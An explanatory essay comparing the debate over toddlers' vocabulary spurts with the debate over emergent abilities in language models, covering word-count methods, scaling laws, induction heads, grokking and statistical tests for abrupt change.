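# What children's vocabulary spurts teach about sudden capability gains in AI

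## What vocabulary spurts and sudden capability gains are

The vocabulary spurt is a supposed switch from slow to fast word learning in the second year of life. Textbooks usually place it at about 50 spoken words. Psychologists have argued for decades about what causes it, and some doubt that any switch takes place. Children clearly do start learning words faster, but the increase could be gradual.

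Since 2022, researchers in artificial intelligence have had an argument similar to an earlier one among psychologists about toddlers. It concerns language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some abilities seemed to be missing from small models and present in large ones, with little in between, and researchers called these emergent abilities. They disagree about whether something changes inside the larger models or whether the tests make gradual progress look sudden.

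### The textbook picture of early word learning

Children say their first words between 8 and 14 months of age and add new ones slowly at first. A typical child says about 50 words at 18 months and about 300 at 24 months. On the usual account, the spurt comes soon after the child passes 50 words. Laura Berk writes in a popular textbook, quoted in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt* (Ganger and Brent, 2004), that children add 1 to 3 new words a month before the spurt and that many add 10 to 20 a week after it.

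These round numbers aren't quite consistent. A child who started at 8 months and learned 3 words a month would have 30 words at 18 months, well short of 50. I-LABS's *Vocabulary Growth*, a teaching page from a University of Washington institute, gives a much faster rate for the slow stage, with just over 30 words by 15 months, or about 10 a month. The size of the spurt depends on which starting rate is used. Going from 10 words a month to 10 or 20 a week is a fourfold to ninefold increase, while from Berk's starting rate it is at least fourteenfold.

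Individual children also differ widely from the average. The 47 toddlers in *Toddlers’ Ability to Leverage Statistical Information to Support Word Learning* said an average of 73 words at 18 months and 328 at 24 months, but at 18 months one said none and another said 271. I-LABS describes two imaginary children, one who gains words slowly from 14 to 18 months and then reaches 100 by 19 months, and another who gains words steadily throughout, which I-LABS says is also normal.

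Most children learn words faster at 24 months than at 14. This is a spurt in the weaker sense, meaning any speeding up, and nobody disputes it. Researchers disagree about whether children change abruptly from a slower rate of learning to a faster one.

### How researchers count a toddler's words

Children usually understand many more words than they say. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, speech is hard to produce, and a child can often understand speech while knowing only part of a word's meaning, such as that "gazelle" names some kind of animal. The vocabulary spurt is a claim about the words children say.

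The older way to count a child's words is to keep a diary. For Ganger and Brent's study, parents of twins wrote down every different word each twin used each day, including words the child had said before. They marked immediate imitations, which didn't count, and posted the pages to the laboratory every week. A diary like this dates each new word to within a day or so, so researchers can work out how fast a child is learning at any point. It also takes parents a lot of work. Ganger and Brent started with 98 pairs of twins. They dropped diaries that had long gaps, too few words or too many words in the first week, and kept only one twin from each pair, which left 20 children for their main analysis.

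Most large studies instead use a checklist called the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory, or CDI. Marchman (2023), in *Parent report of early child language*, traces it back to the diary studies and explains that it relies on parents being better at recognising words on a list than at recalling them. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions*, a 2026 review, describes the two long forms of the American English version. The form for children of 8 to 18 months lists 396 words, and parents mark whether the child "understands" or "understands and says" each one. The form for older children, from 16 months, lists about 680 words, and parents mark only those the child both understands and says.

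The instructions in *MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories* (Marchman, Dale and Fenson, 2023) tell parents to tick a word as spoken if the child knows what it means and says it unprompted. Mispronounced words count, as do family words like "Nana" for grandma. Meaningless strings of sounds and words the child repeats on request don't count.

Parents are decent observers of their children's vocabulary. Ganger and Brent cite a correlation of 0.72 between the CDI and a laboratory measure of spoken vocabulary. The checklist is also cheap enough to use on a large scale. In 2023, Marchman counted more than 80,000 completed forms in 38 languages in the public database Wordbank.

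The CDI has limits that matter for an argument about sudden change. It is not an exhaustive inventory of what a child knows, as *Word usage as measured by parental checklists and language samples* points out, so words off the list go uncounted. Parents usually complete it at intervals of weeks or months, which would make a change of pace that took one week hard to date. Each word is also marked only yes or no, so a word the child is about to say scores the same as one the child has never heard.

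### Training, loss and emergent abilities

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the one that actually came next slightly more probable. Each round of adjustments, usually based on many stretches of text at once, is called a training step. A full run takes many thousands of steps.

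Loss is the model's average error at this task. For a single prediction it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct piece:

- a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69,
- a probability of 1/10 gives 2.30,
- a probability of 1/100 gives 4.61.

Perplexity expresses the loss on another scale. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, which means the model's prediction is as uncertain as a random choice among ten equally likely pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats the two as equivalent in a November 2026 proposal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

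Loss is a smooth metric because it reflects partial progress. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 2%, its loss falls, even if it would still get the answer wrong. An all-or-nothing metric counts only complete success, such as an exactly correct sum.

Loss has a convenient regularity. It falls along a predictable curve as model size, training text or computation grows, a pattern that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made famous. A fitted formula for such a curve is a scaling law. For the amount of training text, D, a common version is

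L = E + B / D^β

where L is the loss, E is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself, and B and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. The part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same proportion each time D grows tenfold. If β were 0.1, for example, ten times as much text would remove about a fifth of it, and the next tenfold increase would remove about a fifth of what remained. Progress is steady, then, but it gets expensive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that the slope can differ from one experimental setting to another, so that a scaling law is a local description of the data and not a universal theorem.

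Loss in this sense describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage, even though that is where models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

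Loss falls smoothly, but people mostly care about what a model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases in which ability did not seem to follow that smooth curve. The paper defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

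One of their examples is an arithmetic test in which models added and subtracted three-digit numbers and multiplied two-digit ones after seeing two worked examples. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several tenfold increases in training computation, and then the version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better than chance. Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern, but its jump came at 68 billion parameters and about five times as much computation. Far stronger models have long since replaced both, but the difference between them still shows that the threshold depends on the model as well as the task. Wei and colleagues noted that better data, for instance, might bring out an ability in a smaller model.

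The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still introduces emergent abilities with Wei and colleagues' definition, followed immediately by the objection that the jumps may come from the choice of metric.

### Three horizontal axes

A graph can plot an AI system's ability against any of three quantities, and people who say an ability "appeared suddenly" often don't say which one they mean.

One is the number of training steps within a single run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined copies of small models saved at different points in training. On a simple task of continuing a repeated pattern, the probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The timing of the jump was partly due to chance. Models of the same size that differed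 only in their random starting values picked up the ability at different steps, and some of the smallest models never did.

Another axis is size or computation across models, which Wei and colleagues used. Each point is a separate model, usually at the end of its training, so the graph doesn't show a single learner improving. If the next smaller model in the family is half the size, the graph has no data between the two. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned the pattern task earlier on average and more reliably, so part of what looks like a size threshold may be a rising chance that a run succeeds before it ends.

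Most news coverage plots capability against calendar time, with one point for each release. This mixes several causes, since newer models tend to have had more computation but have also had better data and better reinforcement learning. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to separate these causes for models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that is right, about half of the progress over time would not show up in loss, though Ivanov is unsure whether the figure holds for the leading companies' closed models.

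A child's vocabulary growth can be tracked only against age or experience, measured as the number of words heard. Children hear roughly 100,000 to a million words a month, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). The nearest equivalent in AI is progress over a single training run. The match is imperfect because a toddler's memory and processing speed improve during the same months, while a model's parameter count stays fixed throughout training. Child development also has no equivalent to training a new version of a model with ten times as many parameters.

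### What "abrupt" can mean

The word "abrupt" causes as much trouble as the axes do. It has at least three meanings here.

A sudden gain can mean a steep rise, with a lot of change over a short stretch of the horizontal axis. How steep the rise looks depends on the graph's scale. Plots of AI ability usually give each tenfold increase in computation the same width. Suppose a model's score grew in exact proportion to computation, from 1% to 10% to 100% over two tenfold increases. On such a plot, this steady improvement would look nearly flat at first and then rise steeply.

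A spurt or sudden gain can mean a true break between two stages. Ganger and Brent define this break precisely for children. The rate of learning may rise within each stage, but it must change faster at the transition than before or after it. They call the transition an inflection point.

"Sudden" can also mean that nobody predicted the rise, which depends on the forecasters as much as on the learner. Wei and colleagues' definition includes this meaning.

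Any of the three can occur without the others. Parents can expect a steep rise in vocabulary between 18 and 24 months, because nearly every textbook predicts one. A child who went from learning 10 new words a month to 14 and stayed there would have had a true break, but probably no one at home would notice. A skill can grow slowly and still surprise everyone if nobody was testing it.

A steep rise and a true break are the hardest patterns to tell apart by eye. The table shows two invented children who say their first words just after their first birthday. The gradual learner picks up 12 words in the first two months, and each later two-month period adds 16 more words than the one before. The switching learner picks up words at one constant rate until 18 months and at a different constant rate after that.

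| Age in months | Gradual learner: new words in the past two months | Gradual learner: total | Switching learner: new words in the past two months | Switching learner: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| 16 | 28 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 18 | 44 | 84 | 20 | 60 |
| 20 | 60 | 144 | 84 | 144 |
| 22 | 76 | 220 | 84 | 228 |
| 24 | 92 | 312 | 84 | 312 |

The gradual learner adds 16 more words in each two-month period than in the one before, so the curve of its total vocabulary has no inflection point. But it takes four months to reach the first 40 words and then adds 92 in the last two months. On a graph tall enough to show all 312 words, the early part looks nearly flat and the curve seems to take off around 18 months.

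The switching learner did switch, from learning 20 words per period to learning 84. But the two children's totals are never more than 24 words apart in the table, and they are identical at 16, 20 and 24 months. If a diary missed a few words, or the data came from a CDI form every couple of months, it would be hard to tell the children apart by their totals. The difference is clear only in the columns of new words, which is why Ganger and Brent tested the rate of learning rather than vocabulary size.

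### Four explanations

Psychologists and AI researchers have proposed much the same four explanations for gains that look sudden. The learner may gain something new that triggers the ability, such as a toddler's insight that things have names. The jump may come from how people measure learning, for instance from a score that gives no credit for partial progress. Learning may proceed at a constant pace while the number of items fully learned grows faster and faster, because a few items are easy and most are hard. *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (McMurray, 2007) makes this argument for words. Or learning may speed up because the words or skills a learner already has make the next ones easier to pick up.

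## The view that a new ability switches on

The most direct explanation for a sudden gain is that the learner has acquired something new, such as an insight in a toddler or an internal mechanism in a language model.

If a new ability causes the sudden gain, it should appear just before the gain, and a learner who lacks it shouldn't show the gain. Psychologists have mostly been able to check only the timing. AI researchers can also add a mechanism to a model, or stop one from forming, and see whether that changes when the jump happens.

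### What could set off a vocabulary spurt

The best-known candidate for the new ability is the naming insight. Young one-year-olds often use a word only as part of a routine, such as saying "bye-bye" while waving. In the 1970s and 1980s, according to Ganger and Brent, Dore, McShane and others proposed that children later realise that words refer to things, and then learn new words quickly. Reznick and Goldfield proposed a stronger version in 1992, in which children realise that everything has a name. The stronger version explains a spurt better, since a child who expects every object to have a name has a reason to seek out the names they don't know.

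Researchers can't observe an insight directly, so they looked for its effects. Goldfield and Reznick studied 18 children and found that 13 had a spurt, which they defined as learning 10 new words within two and a half weeks. This is decent evidence that many children reach a fast pace, but the result would have been the same if the 13 children had sped up for some reason other than an insight.

The timing is also a problem for this view. In a looking-while-listening test, an infant sees two pictures and hears a question such as "Where's the banana?" while researchers measure how long the infant looks at each picture. *The Comprehension Boost in Early Word Learning* (Bergelson, 2020) reviews studies in which infants of 6 to 9 months already showed some understanding of common nouns. If that's right, children have some grasp of what words are for about a year before the usual age of the spurt.

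However, the finding is not secure. In *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?*, Kartushina and Mayor (2019) could not reproduce it unless the infants had extra cues from how common the words were. *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations in German-Learning 6- to 14-Month-Olds* reports another failure to reproduce it. An infant might also look at the banana out of habit, without understanding that the word refers to it. The idea of a naming insight could survive in that form, but it would be very hard to test.

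Gopnik and Meltzoff (1987) proposed a trigger that is easier to observe. They gave children objects of two kinds and looked for the age at which a child sorts them into two groups. They dated the start of a spurt to when a child learned at least 10 new object names in three weeks. Sorting improved around the time of the spurt. They argued that a child has to understand that objects come in everyday categories, such as cups and dogs, before learning names for them.

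Mervis and Bertrand (1994) found the same link and added another skill. A child who hears a made-up word while looking at a cup and an unfamiliar gadget may conclude that the word names the gadget. They called this the novel name–nameless category principle and argued that both the spurt and the sorting depend on it. The principle would help because it lets a child attach a new word to the right object without anyone pointing.

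The link between sorting and the spurt did not hold up well. Ganger and Brent list three papers from the 1990s that dispute it, by Woodward and colleagues, Gershkoff-Stowe and colleagues, and Schafer and Plunkett. The evidence for the naming principle is mixed. Meylan and Bergelson (2021), in *Learning through processing*, report that children use it readily only from about 17 months, which fits a spurt at 18 months. The principle may speed up word learning, but younger infants learn words without it, and toddlers who hear more than one language rely on it less.

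Cause and effect could also run the other way. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, ran two experiments on whether learning object names trains children to attend to the properties that matter for naming. If so, a growing vocabulary would improve a child's sense of categories, and the two would still rise together.

Even the date of a spurt depends on the definition. Gopnik and Meltzoff required 10 new object names in three weeks, while Mervis and Bertrand required 10 new words in two weeks. The invented gradual learner from the previous section learns words at a steadily increasing rate. If all of that child's words were object names, the child would meet the first definition at about 15 months and the second at about 17 months. Any skill that improved in those two months could be mistaken for the trigger of a spurt, even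 though the child's learning never suddenly sped up.

### Triggers that affect speech

A child who understands a word may still be unable to say it, so some researchers have looked for triggers closer to speech. Plunkett (1993) suggested that the spurt comes once children have learned segmentation, or picking out separate words from running speech. Bergelson cites a study in which infants who segmented speech better at seven and a half months said more words at 24 months. That supports a connection, but it also shows that the skill starts developing long before the spurt. Dapretto and Bjork (2000) argued that the trigger is word retrieval, the ability to call up a known word when the child wants to say it. Better retrieval would produce a spurt in speech even if understanding grew steadily.

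The most detailed case comes from Elsen (1996), *Interrelations between Phonological and Lexico-Semantic Development*, which draws on a diary that one German girl's mother kept throughout the child's waking hours. The girl clearly understood *Hund* (dog) but didn't say it. After her grandmother used the baby word *wauwau*, the girl began saying "wawa". She used her word for "shut" to refer to keys.

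She suddenly began adding new words faster just before she turned 15 months, and her pronunciation improved in the same weeks. She had been avoiding fricatives, the hissing sounds in words such as *Schuh* and *Tasse*. The share of her new words containing a fricative rose from 57% in the middle of the month to 75% at the end. Within five days she also began making recognisable attempts at *Hund*, *Buch* (book), *Schlüssel* (key), *Vogel* (bird) and *Papier* (paper), most of which she had replaced with something easier.

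This is a better explanation than most, because it accounts for which words the child could now say and why she couldn't say them before. But the evidence comes from one child, and her pronunciation may have improved because she was talking more. Her spurt also came several months before the textbook age, so the same trigger may not apply to other children.

Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen triggers, and there is some evidence that most of them appear at about the same time as the vocabulary spurt. But this timing is weak evidence that any of them causes the spurt, because nearly all of a toddler's skills improve during the second year. And when Ganger and Brent tested individual children for a true break in the rate of learning, they found one in only a few.

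### Older infants as better learners

The best recent evidence that something changes inside the child concerns understanding, and it comes from a younger age. Bergelson brought together six sets of looking-while-listening data, each from 30 to 73 infants. Performance improved markedly at around 12 to 14 months, both for nouns and other kinds of words and for familiar and unfamiliar pictures. On CDI forms, which parents fill in, the number of words children understand instead rises steadily from 8 to 18 months. Bergelson trusts the laboratory tests more, because parents have to guess what a child who barely speaks has understood.

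Bergelson used monthly home recordings of 44 infants from 6 to 17 months to check whether parents start talking more, or more clearly, around the first birthday. Infants differed a lot from each other in the number of nouns they heard, the number of different nouns, how often the named object was present, and the mix of sentence types. But each infant's experience on these measures stayed much the same from month to month. Bergelson concludes that infants get better at using what they hear.

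The accumulator model is a serious alternative to that conclusion. In this model, an infant gathers evidence about a word with every exposure, and the word counts as learned once the evidence reaches a threshold. If many common words reached the threshold at about the same age, comprehension would jump even though the infant's way of learning had not changed. In a version by Mollica and Piantadosi (2017), a typical word takes about 20 months to learn because it needs about 10 useful encounters, which come on average once every two months. Bergelson objects that the model doesn't define a useful encounter, which makes it hard to disprove. A fair test would be to teach new words to infants of different ages with the same number of exposures. If the older infants learned more, the simple accumulator model would fail the test.

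In *Experience Shapes Early Noun Comprehension from 8-18 Months*, Zhu, Kalenkovich and colleagues (2025) tested the 44 recorded infants every two months, partly on words taken from each infant's home recordings. How often a word occurred predicted how well infants understood it at 12 and 14 months, but not earlier or later. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that infants of 16 to 18 months learn more efficiently and need fewer repetitions.

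An accumulator could produce the same pattern, though. At 8 months few words would have reached the threshold, and by 18 months nearly all the common ones would have, so frequency would make a visible difference only between those ages.

A much larger dataset shows smoother improvement. In *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, Frank, Marchman and colleagues combined 26 datasets covering 2,555 English-speaking children from 6 months to 6 years. Accuracy in recognising words rose roughly with the logarithm of age, so children improved quickly at first and then progressively more slowly, as people do with most practised skills.

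This is evidence against a series of switches across early childhood, but it is weaker evidence against a boost at 12 to 14 months. Only two of the 26 datasets include any infants under 12 months, and those two supply less than 6% of the trials. The analysis also compared only smooth curves, so it did not test for a break around the first birthday.

The comprehension boost comes several months before the textbook vocabulary spurt, so it can't be the same event. Meylan and Bergelson place it in the middle of three phases:

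- up to about 10 months, infants slowly build associations with words they hear constantly,
- at about 12 to 14 months comes the comprehension boost,
- from about 17 months, toddlers combine clues from grammar, speakers' intentions and words they already know.

The last phase fits a spurt at 18 months fairly well. But it involves several skills working together rather than a single insight, and Meylan and Bergelson do not settle what causes the earlier boost.

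### How an induction head works

Language models offer a clearer case, because researchers can see the mechanism. Most are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads. At every position in the text, an attention head gives weights to earlier positions and copies information from those with high weights. These weights form the head's attention pattern, and training determines how the head produces it.

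An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a news story introduces someone with an unusual name and later repeats the first name, a model with induction heads can supply the surname, even if the name never appeared in its training data.

For the sequence A B C A B, the next piece should be C. The mechanism takes two attention heads in different layers, and it works like this:

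1. A head in an earlier layer copies information to each position about the piece just before it. The position that holds C now also carries a record that B came before it.
2. At the final B, a head in a later layer compares B with these records. The record at C matches, so that position gets a high weight.
3. The later head copies C forward, which raises the predicted probability that C comes next.

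Neither head can do this job by itself, because the later head needs the earlier head's records to find a match, and those records are useless until another head uses them. This dependence alone suggests why the ability might arrive all at once.

Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that a new ability does switch on during training. They compared copies of models saved at different points in training, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Induction heads formed within a short period, during which the models also became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of a text to predict or carry out what comes next. The training loss, which measures a model's average error, showed only a small bump despite this large change in ability.

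Newer work suggests that attention mechanisms form at different times, not in one big transition. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked models with about a billion active parameters. The induction mechanism reached its full size after 20 to 23 billion pieces of text with one training dataset, and after about 6 billion with another. In models trained on the first dataset, a different change, in which heads come to put much of their attention on the very start of the text, reached its halfway mark more than ten times later than the induction mechanism. This later change was sharp in one model and gradual in two others, so whether a mechanism arrives abruptly depends on the data and the design of the model.

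An abrupt change can also be predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a simple formula for when induction heads form, based on the number of text samples in each training step and the length of each sample. Model size does not affect the timing. Larger models still learn Baherwani and colleagues' repeated-pattern task sooner, so forming the heads and becoming able to use them for a particular task may be separate events.

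### Experiments that move the jump

So far this is the same kind of evidence as in the child studies, with better measurements. Two things happened in the same window, but many other things also change in a model over a few thousand training steps, and any of them could be the real cause. Removing the induction heads from a finished model doesn't identify the cause, because it shows only that the model relies on them once training is over.

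Olsson and colleagues therefore made the mechanism easier to form by altering the model's design so that each position automatically carried information from the position before it. This replaced the earlier head, so the mechanism could fit in a single layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired a kind of in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the jump came earlier. If the heads had merely appeared at the same time as the real cause, making them easier to form shouldn't have moved the jump.

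Baherwani and colleagues did something similar with finished training runs. They used the Pythia models, whose developers saved a copy every 1,000 steps over a run of 143,000. For each ability, the team took the first copy that had it and the copy just before. They ran the same text through both and made attention heads in the earlier copy use the later copy's attention patterns. They tested each head separately and picked the 16 that helped most. Transplanting the patterns for those 16 heads gave the earlier copy most of the missing ability.

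The older copy had evidently learned nearly everything it needed except the right attention pattern. Given that pattern, it could already produce the right answer. For the repetition task, the important heads included one that attends to the previous position and one that copies, much like the pair in an induction head.

The jump doesn't depend on an all-or-nothing metric, either. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, points out that the jump also appears in the probability of the right answer, which reached about 0.6 in one model. But the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart, so a rise spread over several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

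An artificial task shows why there might be a long wait before a jump. Baherwani and colleagues gave a small transformer strings of 16 random zeros and ones. The correct digit at each output position was 1 if three particular input positions held an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16. A model that has found two of the right three still does no better than chance, because the unknown third digit is equally likely to make the answer 0 or 1. So the loss for that output stays flat until the model has found all three, then falls sharply.

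The pattern of difficulty fits a search through combinations of positions. The task was easy when each answer depended on very few positions or nearly all of them, and hardest in between, where there are the most combinations. Choosing 8 positions out of 16 gives 12,870 possibilities, and choosing 16 out of 32 gives about 600 million. With 32 positions, the models could no longer learn the middle cases. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right positions in the 16-digit task, the flat stretches disappeared and the model learned almost at once.

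*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a two-layer model to 19 adjustable numbers. Three of them carry out the steps of an induction head. These three grew large during training, and their growth drove the drop in loss. When the researchers removed the other 16, the induction head formed just as well and slightly sooner.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues studied models that learn to fill in missing words. During training, some attention heads abruptly began to follow grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. The loss fell steeply at the same time, and performance on grammar tests improved afterwards. When the researchers suppressed these attention patterns during training, the models did not develop the same grammatical abilities.

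The switch view is basically correct for these abilities. A model lacked a particular mechanism, and supplying or blocking it changed what the model could do. But the models were small and the tasks were simple. The largest Pythia model in the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues had 410 million parameters. Finding a bug in a large program probably takes many mechanisms, and if a model acquires them at different times, the skill may improve gradually. The 16-digit task is a small example of this, since the fall in its total loss combines separate drops for separate outputs.

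### Gradual progress under a sudden change

Grokking is a striking example of sudden change in a neural network. Power and colleagues (2022) gave small networks arithmetic problems in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* shows the result for division. The network soon solved every training problem but did little better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, its score on new problems rose steeply to nearly perfect.

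This looks more like an insight than anything in the toddler diaries. The network seems to memorise answers for a long time and then suddenly learn the rule behind them.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a similar network that had learned to add. They worked out how it computed its answers, then measured how strongly that method was present at each stage of training. The method had grown steadily while the score on new problems stayed flat. The score rose when the network lost the memorised answers that had been interfering with the method. Measurements that track a mechanism's growth before it affects performance are called progress measures.

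Barak and colleagues (2022) found something similar in a task much like the one with strings of zeros and ones. Windows on Theory shows that the error rate and the loss both dropped abruptly, while the network's weights on the relevant inputs had been growing more gradually. Because the loss also fell suddenly, replacing an all-or-nothing metric with a smooth one would not have revealed the earlier progress, which was visible only inside the network.

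Induction heads seem to build up in a similar way. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training text most responsible for them. The influential text was spread evenly over training, whereas it should have been concentrated just before the jump if some special text had set the jump off. The researchers then replaced influential samples in a 100-step window during the jump with influential samples from earlier or later in training. These replacements all worked better than random text. The heads kept developing even when the researchers hid 95% of the samples in that window. The paper concludes that steady accumulation leads to a sudden transition once the model has seen enough text.

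This result weakens Bergelson's argument about infants. Bergelson found that infants improved suddenly while their input stayed steady, and inferred that they had become better learners. The induction-head experiments showed the same pattern, but there the improvement came from a gradual build-up that crossed a threshold. Infants may still become better learners at around 12 months, but a sudden improvement on steady input isn't enough to show that they do.

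An ability may still have switched on even if hidden progress came before it. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, so something inside will nearly always be changing gradually. If that ruled out a switch, almost no neural network could have one. Gradual change can also lead to a sudden one, as when water cools steadily and then freezes at a particular temperature. In the grokking network, the ability to solve new problems arrived quickly, even though the method for solving them had developed slowly.

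When progress is hidden, someone tracking the right quantity inside the network could still see a sudden gain coming. The difficulty is knowing which quantity to track. Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for because they built their progress measures after analyzing a network that already had the ability. Researchers have no such guide to a mechanism that no one has yet seen in any model.

Psychologists can't take a child's mind apart to trace how an ability developed, as AI researchers can try to do with a trained model. The insight that things have names might build up gradually over months, but a diary of a child's spoken words would record only the day the new words began to arrive.

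## The view that the jump comes from how learning is measured

Everyone who has proposed a trigger for the vocabulary spurt has assumed that the spurt exists. In 2004 Ganger and Brent pointed out that nobody had properly checked. In 2023 three computer scientists at Stanford made a similar complaint about the emergent abilities of language models.

### Why every child passes the usual tests

Before 2004, researchers identified a spurt in one of three ways. Some assumed that a child with well over 50 words, or older than 20 months, had already had one. Some drew a graph of total vocabulary and looked for a bend. Most set a threshold, and said that the spurt had begun once a child learned a certain number of new words in a certain time. The thresholds varied:

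| Threshold for a spurt | New words per week |
|---|---|
| 10 new words in 14 days | 5 |
| 10 new words in two and a half weeks | 4 |
| 15 new object words in a month | 3.5 |
| 10 new object words in three weeks | 3.3 |
| 12 new words in a month, with a vocabulary of at least 20 | 2.8 |

These thresholds are all low. The typical child learns nearly 10 new words a week between 18 and 24 months. An 18-year-old who knows 60,000 words, the figure Ganger and Brent use, must have averaged about 70 a week since the age of two. So all children eventually cross these thresholds, whether their learning sped up suddenly or gradually. The 13 of 18 children who had a spurt in Goldfield and Reznick's study are those who crossed the threshold while the researchers were tracking them.

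Ninio (1995) dated the spurt to the two-month period in which a child's vocabulary grew most compared with the previous measurement, instead of using a fixed rate. Every child has such a period, so on this definition every child has a spurt.

A child can also pass a threshold without having a spurt. A child may learn a dozen new animal names on a trip to the zoo. That is enough to pass any of the 10-word thresholds, but the child hasn't become better at learning words and may go back to learning two or three a week. Ganger and Brent suggest that this is why so many researchers thought nouns were central to the spurt. Children often learn new nouns in groups, but they would learn few new verbs at a zoo.

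### Ganger and Brent's test for a true break

Ganger and Brent wanted a test that would not count steady acceleration as a spurt. Using the 20 twins' diaries described earlier, they plotted the rate of learning (new words per day) against the number of words the child already had. They used vocabulary size instead of age because the spurt is supposed to come at about 50 words, whatever the child's age. They averaged the rate over nine words at a time to smooth out day-to-day variation.

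They then fitted two curves to each child's data. One was a logistic curve, which has an inflection point:

rate = a / (1 + e^(−b(w − c)))

Here w is the number of words so far, a is the faster rate that the child eventually reaches, b sets how abrupt the change is, and c is the vocabulary size at which it happens. The other was a quadratic curve, which can speed up or level off but has no inflection point:

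rate = pw² + qw + r

Both curves have three adjustable numbers, so neither gains an advantage from having more of them.

To count as having a spurt, a child had to have an inflection point between 20 and 90 words. The data also had to be at least 100 times as probable under the logistic curve as under the quadratic. Ganger and Brent calculated this likelihood ratio by dividing the quadratic's typical error by the logistic's and raising the result to the power of the number of observations. With 100 observations, a child would pass this second test if the quadratic's error was about 5% larger than the logistic's.

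Only 4 of the 20 children passed, and one more came close. Eleven had no inflection point in the right range. Even the 4 don't fit the textbook account very well. One changed pace at 56 words, but the other three did so at 26, 29 and 33.

Ganger and Brent then looked for reasons they might have missed a spurt. Other words could hide a spurt that happens only in nouns, so they repeated the test on nouns alone. One child in 11 passed, and another just missed because the break came at 19 nouns.

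The spurt might also come later. Mervis and Bertrand raised this possibility in 1995, noting that the children without a spurt in Goldfield and Reznick's study had reached only 86 words on average. They reported that some children spurt at about 112 words, though they used a threshold to identify these spurts. Ganger and Brent tested 18 children from the twin study who had reached 150 words. Three had a break, and none came after 91 words.

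A more serious worry is that all these children were twins. Twins get less individual attention from their parents, and a parent recording two children's words may mix up who said what. Ganger and Brent therefore reanalyzed Goldfield and Reznick's data, which came from children who were not twins. They enlarged the published graphs and used grid paper to read off the numbers for 17 of the 18 children. Goldfield and Reznick had found a spurt in 13 of these 17, but only 1 passed the new test, and 1 more was borderline.

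Their last case was Keren, whose mother, Dromi, published a detailed record of her words in 1987. Keren's vocabulary graph appears to rise suddenly, but the logistic and quadratic curves fitted her data almost equally well, explaining 73.2% and 72.4% of the variation in her learning rate.

Of the 38 children, 5 (13%) had a spurt. Including the two borderline cases raises this to 18%, which is presumably the source of the paper's closing figure of "about 1 in 5".

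The twins' diaries are better evidence than the reanalysis of Goldfield and Reznick's data, which have one observation every two and a half weeks, or only about ten in six months. With ten observations, the quadratic's error would have to be nearly 60% larger than the other curve's for a child to pass. For 8 of the 17 children, both curves explained more than 90% of the variation, so their fits differed little. Some of these children may have had a break that the data were too sparse to show.

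A large, lasting break should have been visible in daily records, but for most of the twins it wasn't. Smoothing is a possible problem, because neighbouring averages share most of their words and the formula treats them as independent. But this exaggerates any difference between the curves, so it should have let too many children pass.

Ganger and Brent conclude that the naming insight has little support left, since psychologists proposed it specifically to explain the spurt. They think children speed up because of many small improvements that happen at different times. That seems right for most children, although a minority may still switch abruptly to faster learning.

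### Several small spurts

Dandurand and Shultz (2011), in *A Fresh Look at Vocabulary Spurts*, analyzed the diaries of the same 20 children and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They objected that Ganger and Brent had tried only two curves and allowed for only one spurt. Their program drew a smooth line through each child's total vocabulary and searched for periods when the child learned significantly faster than just before and just after. It found 1 to 6 spurts per child, averaging 3.0. Only three children had a single spurt.

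However, Dandurand and Shultz counted a different kind of spurt, in which learning speeds up and then slows down again. By this definition, a trip to the zoo might cause a spurt, but a permanent switch to a faster rate would not count as one. They accept that illness, mood or a change in surroundings could produce such bursts, and that no statistical method can tell these apart from a change in the child's abilities.

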